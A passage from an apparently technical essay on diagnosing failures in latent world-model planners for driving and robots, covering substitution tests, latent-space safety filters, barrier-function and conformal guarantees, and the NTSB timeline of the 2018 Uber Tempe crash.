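| Correct perception, but not correct dynamics | 80 | 20 |
| Correct dynamics, but not correct perception | 60 | 0 |
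| Either one | 0 | 60 |
| Only both together | 40 | 100 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |

Both systems have failure rates of 20%, 12%, 14% and 2%, so in each, perception accounts for an average of 10 points and dynamics for 8. However, dynamics alone caused 60 accidents in system A and none in system B. An engineer deciding where to spend the budget can use the averages, but investigators of a single crash, such as the 2018 one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, need to know which row that crash belongs to.

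To find out, they would have to rerun that one scene with each combination of repairs, several times each if the planner samples at random. Even then, they may not be able to trace the crash to a single part. If either repair alone would have prevented the crash, both faults were necessary for it, and the test can't single out one as the real cause. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces losses by automated trading agents, cites a similar argument about multi-agent systems, that a failure often has more than one plausible attribution and a benchmark that accepts only one is misleading.

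Jia and colleagues tested how informative a label is about an individual failure. They used two repairs. The one for search failures starts the search from recorded demonstrations, and the one for scoring failures averages the nearest demonstrations without using the model. In 188 failures on PushT, exactly one of the two repairs fixed the plan, and the label matched that repair in 151. Shuffling the labels among failures of the same model would have given about 136 matches, so most of the label's value came from knowing which model had failed. The extra information about individual failures was statistically clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

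### Why latent systems are hard to take apart

The tests above assume that engineers can get a correct version of each part, but a latent state has no independent correct version. A simulator can supply the pedestrian's true position in metres, but the dynamics model needs a vector in its own learned coordinates, which only the system's encoder produces. When Gao and colleagues used the true environment, they still had to pass its images through the original encoder. Anything the encoder omits, such as a roof ladder, is therefore also missing from the "true" latent state.

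Engineers can partly get around this by using a quantity they can measure outside the system. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving model in the CARLA simulator and a probe that detects obstacles. On latent states computed from real observations, the probe distinguished scenes that had an obstacle from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.85. On predicted states, the AUC fell steadily to 0.71 after 15 steps. The paper concludes that the dynamics model loses the information, since the probe stayed the same. That is the most likely explanation, but predicted states can also lie in a region of latent space that the probe wasn't trained on, as they did in small MuZero models. The result comes from a single training run.

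**Components trained together can cancel each other's errors.** Suppose the encoder places pedestrians 2 metres too close, and the dynamics model predicts that hard braking stops the car in 6.3 metres instead of 8.3. For a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, the system predicts a gap of 12 − 6.3 = 5.7 metres, which is correct. If engineers correct only the encoder, the predicted gap grows to 7.7 metres and the car may brake too late. The test would then give perception a negative share of the blame, even though the encoder's original distance was wrong.

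A bad component can also go unnoticed because the others make up for it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the candidates that planners consider in PointMaze. Planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, although the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning had made up for the unreliable score. Replacing the score with a perfect one could raise the success rate by at most nine points, and that gain would greatly understate how bad the original score was.

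A replacement part may also be incompatible with the rest of the system. In the planner with rotated coordinates, a car at position 0 travelling at 10 metres per second has the latent state (−6, 8). If engineers insert the plain values (0, 10) from a more accurate encoder, the planner will treat the car as 6 metres further along the road and travelling at 8 metres per second. A less obvious mismatch may explain why ForeDrive's planner gained so little from latent states of the real future.

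Finally, engineers cannot rerun an incident on a real street. The recording contains only images from the path the car took, and a repaired system that brakes would soon need images from other positions. The pedestrian might also react differently. Engineers can reconstruct the scene in a simulator, but the result then depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) points out that diagnostic tools such as ROCAS, which reruns a scenario while changing the software and physical conditions, need a scenario that can run again. Its own method for heavy vehicles uses only the incident recording and produces a ranked list of hypotheses, which engineers still have to test.

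### True world states in LCDrive

LCDrive, the driving model that alternates between proposed actions and predicted world states, provides the closest thing to a substitution test in a latent driving model. Tan and colleagues trained versions that received true world states in place of predicted ones. They calculated the true states from the recorded positions of other road users. Lower is better on every row:

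| Measure | Predicted states, before reinforcement learning | True states, before reinforcement learning | Predicted states, after reinforcement learning | True states, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human path (m) | 1.668 | 1.268 | 1.626 | 1.197 |
| Off the road within 5 seconds (%) | 3.536 | 3.408 | 3.292 | 3.443 |
| Collision within 2.5 seconds (%) | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.318 |
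| Collision within 5 seconds (%) | 1.591 | 0.905 | 0.836 | 0.867 |

In the finished models, using true states instead of predicted ones reduced the distance from the human path by about a quarter, from 1.626 to 1.197 metres. The collision rate within five seconds was 0.836% with predicted states and 0.867% with true ones, a difference of about seven clips out of 23,758, so the two models were about equally safe by this measure.

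Errors in the predicted world states do cause some collisions. Before reinforcement learning, the five-second collision rate was 1.591% with predicted states and 0.905% with true states. Reinforcement learning then nearly halved collisions in the model with predicted states but barely changed them in the model with true states. Perhaps it taught the first model to drive safely despite its prediction errors, another case of one part compensating for another.

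The comparison can't confirm this, because the models with true and predicted states were trained separately and may differ in more than the accuracy of their world states. The results for individual scenarios suggest that they do. True states reduced the error from 2.385 to 1.220 metres when another vehicle cut in, but raised it from 1.376 to 1.675 metres when the main task was controlling speed. More accurate information shouldn't make a model worse at choosing its speed. A proper substitution test would keep one trained model fixed and change only the states it receives.

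The remaining collisions may also have causes that no world state can fix. Reinforcement learning rewarded both models for staying close to the human path, so it did not directly teach either one to avoid collisions. Other road users follow the recording, so a car behind may hit the test car because the test car slowed down earlier than the human driver had.

The true states replace perception as well as prediction, since they include the positions of other road users during the last second. Two further models help separate the two effects. The average distance from the human path was 1.762 metres without reasoning or any world state, 1.393 with only the true recent positions, and 1.268 with true future states and proposed actions as well. About three quarters of the improvement came from the true recent positions. That share might differ if the information were added in another order, and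 the last step also added computation.

Even the remaining quarter overstates how much a better dynamics model could help. If a pedestrian might either stop or keep walking, the recording shows which she did, but no model could have predicted that with certainty. The "true" states also come from an encoder trained with the rest of the model, so they lack any information the encoder discards.

### A planner failure that began in the training data

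Tian, Wen and Li traced most of the failures in the Wall task to an error in the released training data. The planner had seemed clearly at fault because longer searches ended in more adversarial plans.

Each training example contained an image of the agent and a record of its position. An action of one unit moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rules, and its validation error was normal because the test data contained the same mistake. Suppose the goal is 10 units away. Actions that add up to 5 would reach it, but according to the stored positions they must add up to 10, which would carry the agent 20 units. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

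Tian, Wen and Li fine-tuned the model on corrected positions and left the planner unchanged:

| Model | Success | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 39% | 52% |
| Released model with the round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on positions read from the images | 85% | 3% |

Additional training might have helped by itself, so the model was also fine-tuned on the original, incorrect positions. This reached only 42% on 50 problems, compared with 84% for corrected positions, which makes the diagnosis convincing.

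The round-trip check recovered nearly as much as the corrected data, although it changed only how the planner ranks its candidates. Someone who had tried only this repair would probably have blamed the planner. A successful repair shows where engineers can prevent a failure, which may not be where the failure began. Blaming any of the four parts in the braking example would also have been wrong here, because the fault was in the data that shaped the dynamics model. Replacing the dynamics model with a simulator would have traced the failure to that model, but engineers would still have had to inspect the data to find out why the model was wrong.

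### A scoring rule mistaken for a poor model

The reverse mistake is to blame the model for a fault in how the planner uses it. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies planners of the LeWorldModel type. Such a planner predicts $H$ steps ahead and scores each plan by how close it comes to the goal at step $H$. It then executes only the first $K$ steps and plans again.

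The score thus depends on a point in the plan that the system never reaches by following the plan. Suppose a robot plans 25 steps and executes 5. A plan that wastes the first 5 steps and covers the whole distance in the other 20 gets a perfect score. The robot executes the wasted steps, finds another plan of the same kind, and may never arrive. An observer who saw these repeated failures could easily conclude that the model's predictions were bad.

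Vesessook and Yang changed the scoring rule instead of the model. Scoring plans at step $K$ fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, and summing the cost along the whole path fixed much of the problem on a wider set of standard tasks. Neither change was enough in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where planning with the best latent cost succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. A planner given intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so some of that gain may not require a world model.

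*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reaches a similar diagnosis for TwoRoom. LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three versions of the model, those with more accurate one-step predictions planned better over short distances, but the least accurate version planned best over long distances. The paper attributes the failures to the planning objective and concludes that the model needed no improvement.

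The distance to the goal can also make a substitution test misleading. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the learned model with the real simulator on sixteen Metaworld tasks to separate prediction errors from the effect of where the goal lies. It finds that a world model can guide planning only when the goal is close to the end of the predicted trajectory. Jia and colleagues had this problem with Metaworld's official goals, which were too far away for any single plan to reach. In all 44 failures they examined, an expert's opening moves had no lower predicted cost than the planner's candidates. Their rule would have labelled these as scoring failures, even though the planner could not represent a solution. They therefore built shorter tasks before drawing conclusions about the model.

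### Fault attribution in driving systems

Finding the faulty part is much easier when the parts exchange readable messages. Traditional driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can check what each one passed on. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool for such systems that found the right module and message for all eight real bugs it was tested on, taking 2 to 17 minutes for each.

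*MoDitector* (2025) measures each module's errors separately, without blaming one module for mistakes made earlier in the chain. It evaluates the planning module by whether the planned path hits objects that the perception module detected. If perception missed a pedestrian, a path through her doesn't count against the planner. Similarly, it evaluates the control module by how closely the car followed the planned path, whether or not the plan was good. An end-to-end latent planner has no list of detected objects for this comparison, and a list decoded from its latent state may contain objects that the state does not.

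Statistical methods need less access to the modules. *SETA* (2026) runs many tests and measures how strongly each module's errors $FC_i$ go with failures of the whole system. It then turns these scores into shares of blame that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

This can show engineers where to look first, but it is less direct than a substitution test. If two modules both perform poorly at night and only one causes accidents, both will correlate with failure, and the method will assign each a share of the blame. The shares also add up to 1 even when the real cause is something the method doesn't measure, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall data.

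For end-to-end models, most methods look for the responsible feature of the scene instead of the faulty component. *CorrectAD* (2025) shows a language model a video of a collision and asks whether the cause was in the foreground, the background or the weather. An answer such as "a pedestrian in the foreground" may help engineers collect better training data, but they can't tell from it whether the fault was in perception or dynamics.

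*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) tests SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs, on silent failures. In these failures, a disturbance moved the end of the planned path by more than a metre without changing the written reasoning. The researchers knew which disturbance they had applied, so they could check SHAP's rankings. SHAP placed the disturbance among the five most important features in 52.9% of matched cases. The statistical model that SHAP was explaining accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the path's deviation, so SHAP's rankings had a weak basis.

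Other methods divide an end-to-end system into larger pieces. *UniSTPA* (2025) helps engineers list possible causes in advance, from poor training labels to delayed warnings on the road, but does not determine which one caused a given accident. *AgentMoT* (2026) sorts a driving model's failures into errors in generating an action, choosing between the model's pathways, making a high-level decision and carrying out a skill. If the model planned a path through the pedestrian, this method could trace the failure to action generation, but it would not show whether the network had failed to detect her or had wrongly predicted that she would stop.

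## Safety filters and guarantees in latent space

Engineers run substitution tests after a system has failed. A *safety filter* instead monitors each action before the system carries it out, and overrides the action if it predicts that the action would make failure unavoidable. Classical filters need equations of motion and a hand-written definition of failure. Newer ones use a latent world model instead, so they can guard against events that are hard to define by hand, such as spilling food, but the model's mistakes can make them wrong. Most of these newer filters have no guarantee, and the existing guarantees cover less than their names suggest.

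### How a filter finds the point of no return

Failure often becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. The car in the earlier examples needs 8.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 8 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit her, even though a camera image shows no collision yet.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute this point of no return in latent space. They train a classifier $\ell$ on images labelled as safe or failed, which gives each latent state a number that is negative for failure. They then use the dynamics model $g$ to compute a value function $V$, which is negative for every state from which the system will fail whatever it does:

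$$V(z) = \min\Big(\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(g(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

Because the formula takes a maximum over actions and a minimum over time, $V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score the system reaches if it acts as safely as possible from $z$ onwards. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

For example, a car approaching a pedestrian could be in one of three states. In "clear" it can still stop in time, in "late" it can't, and in "collision" it has hit the pedestrian.

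| State | $\ell$ | Next state if it brakes | Next state if it holds speed | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | Clear | Late | 2 |
| Late | 1 | Collision | Collision | −1 |
| Collision | −1 | Collision | Collision | −1 |

The calculation starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the formula to each state until the values stop changing. For "late", both actions lead to a state with value −1, so $V = \min(1, -1) = -1$, although the classifier rated "late" as safe. For "clear", braking keeps the value at 2. The filter predicts the next state for each proposed action and allows the action if that state's $V$ is above a small threshold. In "clear", holding speed leads to a state with value −1, so the filter brakes instead.

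A table is impossible for real latent states, which had 544 numbers in one of the experiments. Nakamura and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning on latent rollouts, using a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big(\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(g(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

Without the discount, the equation can have several solutions. In the example, a value of 0 for "clear" would satisfy it too. The discount leaves only one solution but gives distant failures less weight. If the classifier score is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards, a state $k$ steps before the failure has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is positive seven or more steps before the failure, so even a perfectly trained network would rate those states as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The discount factor therefore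 has to be very close to 1.

The maximum in the formula also favours actions whose danger the model underestimates, so the escape route that makes a state look safe may exist only in the model. Planners that search for a low predicted cost have the same weakness.

### Tests with a simulated car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car moving at constant speed has to steer around a circular obstacle. Their latent filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives and misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a similar filter that received the car's true position. From 250 starting states where the exact solution avoids the obstacle, the latent filter avoided it 240 times and the other filter 246 times. This is a good result, but the images showed everything that mattered for safety.

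They also trained a world model on drives that contained no right turns. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could only escape by turning right. This error was cautious, but a world model trained without icy roads could easily lead a filter to mark unsafe states as safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the value function flagged the danger at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of failure, over 50 attempts each:

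| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, lenient threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best, but one attempt in five still failed. With so few attempts, part of the drop from 18 failures to 10 may be due to chance.

The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were lifts without a spill and 150 were lifts with one. The researchers deliberately trained a bad lifting policy by sealing the bag during its demonstrations. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing only one Skittle in three of them. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts both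 with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black, but not with the stiffer bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar while the dynamics model mispredicted how they would move. These trials replayed one recorded movement, so they do not give failure rates.

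The researchers acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function $V$ can all be wrong. Even if $V$ were computed perfectly, it would show only that the robot avoids what its own model represents as failure.

### Dangers that a camera cannot show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways a filter can lack the information it needs. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not reveal whether the system is violating a safety limit now. For example, a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate must not let the wax get hotter than 72 °C, but a colour camera cannot measure temperature. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible once it happens, but the observations do not show that it is coming. In the example for this gap, the robot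 tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty.

Both gaps had large effects. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one with only a colour camera did so in 3. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

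**Diagnosis.** To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, $H$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The result is 0 if the observation contains no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines safety. For the wax, it was 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with infrared. Classification accuracy was less sensitive, at 87% and 97%, because a classifier that always predicts "safe" scores well when failures are rare. The researchers estimate the quantity with a linear probe, which gives only a lower bound, so a low value suggests but doesn't prove that the information is missing.

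This measure did not reveal the problem with the rice. Colour images scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see. To detect a prediction gap, the researchers roll the model out for 16 steps and compare the predicted safety labels with what happened. Even then, the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely differed between the colour-only model (0.988) and the one with touch (0.991). The difference was clear only in cases where the two models disagreed, where the colour-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch was right 75% of the time. An engineer without a second sensor could not have made that comparison and would probably have accepted the score of 0.988.

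To remedy the problem with the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model that received only colour images but also had to predict infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It acted earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and its timing varied more, because colour images still did not show the temperature. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when to lift it.

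For the rice, they kept the model and changed the threshold so that the robot tilted the bottle only when the predicted risk was very low. They used conformal prediction, explained below, to choose a threshold that would let through at most about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. With a full bottle, the filter with touch and the colour-only filter each allowed 7 spills in 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours and the colour-only filter allowed 9. The colour-only filter was as safe as the filter with touch because it refused most pours, including harmless ones.

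In one simulation, a vehicle started on a hot disc and had to leave before it overheated, but colour images showed burn marks only after it had left. The filter trained on colour images stopped the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without any visible sign, while the filter with infrared images drove it off. The colour-image filter had learned to prevent visible burn marks rather than overheating. A car's filter could fail in the same way if it favoured manoeuvres that hide a pedestrian from the cameras.

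### Filters that avoid unfamiliar states

A filter could also treat the model's own uncertainty as a danger. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy developed such a filter in 2025. It measures how far several learned predictions of the next latent state disagree, and counts a state as a failure if the disagreement $u$ is above a threshold $\tau$. One way to write this is to replace the classifier score with

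$$\ell'(z, u) = \min\big(\ell(z),\; \tau - u\big)$$

The recursion then marks known failures and unfamiliar states as unsafe, along with every state from which the system cannot avoid reaching one. If the predictions for a stiff bag of M&M's disagreed strongly, the robot would stop lifting it.

However, the predictions may not disagree if the encoder maps the M&M's bag to nearly the same latent state as a Skittles bag. Every predictor may then confidently make the same wrong prediction.

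Uncertainty about the world needs different treatment from uncertainty about the model. Suppose a car's model samples ten futures, and a pedestrian stops in nine of them. If $V$ is 2 in those nine and −1 in the other, the average is 1.7 and the filter lets the car continue. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a filter could use the worst of several samples instead of the average. This car would then brake, but it would also brake for many pedestrians who were going to stop.

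Wan and colleagues describe two related designs. LS3 restricts a robot's planner to plans that end among states visited in earlier successful runs. The other is a filter that uses a barrier function to correct the robot's movement gradually, instead of switching suddenly to a fallback action.

### Transferring a barrier function to the physical system

A barrier function can also prove that a system will stay safe. It gives each state a number $b$ that is zero or higher inside a chosen safe region, and it must satisfy

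$$b(\text{next state}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(\text{current state})$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the system never leaves the region. Finding such functions is computationally hard for systems with many variables. A latent space with only a few numbers makes the search easier, but the resulting proof applies to the model and not yet to the machine.

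Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when the proof carries over. Let $x$ be the complete physical state, $f(x)$ the physical state one step later, and $g_\pi(z)$ the latent state that the model predicts under the same controller. The encoder $h$ here reads the physical state directly. The researchers require that encoding the real next state gives almost the same result as predicting it from the encoded current state:

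$$\big\| h(f(x)) - g_\pi(h(x)) \big\| \le e \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

This $e$ is the one-step error from the earlier bound on rollouts. If $b$ changes by at most $L_b$ per unit of latent distance, the real system satisfies a slightly weaker inequality:

$$b\big(h(f(x))\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b\big(h(x)\big) - L_b\, e$$

The barrier value of the real system can then become negative, but not lower than $-L_b e/\alpha$. With $L_b = 2$, $e = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is −0.2. From −0.2, the next barrier value is at least $0.9 \times (-0.2) - 0.02 = -0.2$. By the theorem, if all latent states with $b$ at or above this limit are safe, a system that starts in one of the corresponding physical states stays among them. A latent state is safe only if no unsafe physical state has the same encoding.

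This certifies that the physical system will never fail from those starting states, with no probability attached. It covers only the controller in the proof, and each condition needs somebody who can check it:

| Condition | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The barrier inequality holds for every latent state in the region | The developer, because it involves only the developer's own networks. It is feasible with very few latent numbers but not with hundreds of thousands |
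| $b$ changes by at most $L_b$ per unit | The developer, by analysing the network that computes $b$ |
| The one-step error is at most $e$ for every physical state in the region | Someone with an exact model of the physical system, since road tests only provide samples |
| No unsafe physical state shares an encoding with the certified states | Someone who can describe and encode every unsafe physical state |

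Wan and colleagues note that a neural network that approximates a barrier function must be verified separately, because the proof applies only to the exact function. The third condition is even harder, because the theorem depends on the largest error anywhere in the region, while Lutkus and colleagues train their encoder and dynamics model to reduce the average of this error over recorded data. Their case studies are a pole on a cart, with a state described by four numbers, and a pair of vehicles that must not collide.

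Both gaps from the cooking experiments would invalidate the proof. Wax at 70 °C and at 74 °C can look identical, so their shared latent state cannot count as safe. A full and an empty bottle also look the same before the robot tilts them, but only the full one spills. A single prediction cannot match both outcomes, so $e$ is at least half the latent distance between them. Training cannot reduce $e$ below that bound without another sensor.

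### TaxiNet and the proof over generated images

Researchers had already attempted a proof for a controller that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The controller relies on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera. A proof has to cover every image the network might receive, but no equation gives the image for each position.

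Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a learned image generator in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained it on flight simulator images to produce a runway image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for other variation between images. They then connected the generator to TaxiNet to form a single network with four inputs, which was small enough for existing verification tools. Using those tools, they showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre.

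The proof certifies the simulated aircraft's path for every image the generator can produce. It does not cover camera images the generator cannot produce, such as one with a vehicle on the runway if the training images contained none. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generated images covered the simulator's images, but that measurement is a test on samples and is not part of the proof.

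Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak (2024) later made this kind of proof more precise by combining several steps of the control loop into one large network, so that less error builds up between steps. Their guarantee still depends on the image generator. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) gave up certainty and calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. To do this, they replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet makes each kind of mistake on a set of test images. Their method needs no image generator, but the result holds only if the test images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter.

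### What 99 test rollouts can certify

*Conformal prediction* also relies on representative tests, but it needs no assumption about how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose engineers roll out a car's world model on 99 recorded drives and measure how far each prediction ends up from what happened. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as their bound. A new drive from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest. It exceeds the bound only if it has one of the five highest ranks, so the probability is 5%. In general, with $n$ rollouts and an error rate $\delta$, the bound is the error at position

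$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

This works for any model, because a bad model gets a large bound. It requires *exchangeability*, which means the order of the 100 drives carries no information about their errors. A hundred frames from one drive would not qualify, because neighbouring frames have similar errors.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 drives the engineers might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 5% is also an average over drives, so the bound could fail in every scene with a pedestrian if such scenes made up less than 5% of the total.

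**From latent units to metres.** Converting a bound on latent error into metres requires a probe. Suppose a probe reads the car's position to within $\eta$ metres from correct latent states, and its reading changes by at most $K$ metres per unit of latent distance. A latent error of $d$ then means a position error of at most $Kd + \eta$. In the planner with rotated coordinates, the position is exactly $0.8q + 0.6r$, so $K = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, and a latent error of 0.57 means a position error of at most 0.57 metres. If engineers multiplied every latent number by 10, $K$ would fall to 0.1 and the bound in metres would stay the same. In a real system, $K$ and $\eta$ would have to hold for every state, which is hard to establish. Engineers can more easily compare the probe's readings with laser measurements on the 99 drives and take the 95th smallest error in metres.

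Such a guarantee is easy to misread. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues collected 50 movements that caused a spill and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest risk the model had predicted for them. This certifies that the filter allows at most about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill, but not that 88% of the allowed movements are safe. With equal numbers of full and empty bottles, the colour-only filter allowed 7 spills and 9 harmless pours, so 44% of the allowed movements caused a spill. For the filter with touch, the share was 7 of 37, or 19%.

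### Why the bound can fail when a planner chooses

The bound was calculated correctly for the test drives, but its guarantee relies on exchangeability, which the planner breaks by choosing which rollout to execute. If the planner compares 300 candidates whose errors are distributed like those of the 99 test drives, about 15 will exceed the bound. Because planners favour plans that the model rates too highly, the chosen plan is more likely than the others to be among the 15. If a large error always made a plan look good, the planner would choose one of the 15 almost every time, and a bound meant to fail in 5% of cases would fail in nearly all of them.

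Engineers can correct for this in several ways, each with its own cost:

- They can calibrate on plans that the planner chose itself, by running the complete system 99 times and recording the error of each executed plan. Kim and colleagues did something similar, since their 50 spills came from the policy that the filter later monitored. If the planner then uses the bound to choose its plans, its choices change and the engineers have to calibrate again.
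- They can make the bound hold for all candidates at once. Sharing a 5% error rate among 300 candidates leaves 0.017% for each, which takes at least 5,999 calibration rollouts. Those would have to use randomly sampled actions, as the candidates do, and nobody can collect them safely in traffic. This also covers only the planner's first batch, because the model's predictions influence every later one.
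- They can enlarge the bound to allow for a difference between calibration and use. Wan and colleagues describe *robust conformal prediction*, which does this, but somebody has to decide in advance how large the difference may be.

### Planning inside a calibrated tube

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, built conformal bounds into a planner called SLS². For each latent state and action, a network estimates the likely size and direction of the prediction error, in the form of a matrix $\Sigma$. The planner scores an actual error $\epsilon$ by

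$$r = \epsilon^\top \Sigma^{-1} \epsilon$$

so an error counts for less where the network expects a large one. Conformal prediction on held-out data then gives a bound on $r$, which defines an ellipsoid of possible errors around each prediction. To cover a whole plan of $T$ steps with an error rate of $\delta$, each step gets a rate of $\delta/T$. For 15 steps and 5%, that is one in 300, which takes at least 299 calibration examples.

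The planner propagates these ellipsoids from step to step to form a *tube*, a region around the planned path that should contain the real latent states. It also computes feedback corrections that keep the tube narrow. A plan is acceptable only if a learned classifier labels the whole tube safe.

The theorem guarantees that the encoded states and the controls stay inside the tube for the entire plan with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, but a planner's choices can break this assumption. It also relies on a controller correct for a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the proof contains no term for the error of that approximation. The theorem does not guarantee that the classifier is correct. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately, on images that violate the constraint, but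 the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts and may find ones that it accepts wrongly.

To reduce the mismatch, they collected calibration data from rollouts with varied starts and goals, and required the tube to stay inside a region that contains most of the calibration states. This keeps the planner away from obviously unfamiliar states. But this requirement would probably not have stopped the adversarial plans in the Wall task, because nearly all of them ended in predicted states that looked as familiar as real ones.

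The researchers compared planners on two tasks with about 35 runs each. In one, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, and in the other, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows how often each planner respected the constraint:

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 100% |
| Classifier and familiar region, no tube | 31% | 69% |
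| Classifier only | 25% | 78% |
| Latent reachability filter | 0% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 54% |

The tube was clearly responsible for the improvement, since restricting the planner to familiar states without one helped slightly on one task and did slightly worse on the other. The reachability filter did worse on the rope task than no filter, which Nath and colleagues attribute to a value function that failed to separate safe from unsafe states. On a third task, which limited the angle of an arm's joint, neither the same kind of filter nor SLS² had any violations.

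These runs are too few to confirm a low failure rate. Even with 35 safe runs out of 35, the true failure rate could still be about 8%. SLS² took 0.36 seconds per step on the cube and 0.65 on the rope. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 3.6 and 6.5 metres in those times.

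## Crash investigations and safety standards

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system's separate parts exchanged named quantities, such as an object's type and predicted path, so investigators could find out what it had predicted. A latent planner would leave much less evidence that investigators could read, and current safety standards do not require it to leave more.

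### The Tempe crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, built a timeline from the system's records. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) at night, on a lit stretch of road with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
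| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
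| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It therefore did not predict that she would cross the road.

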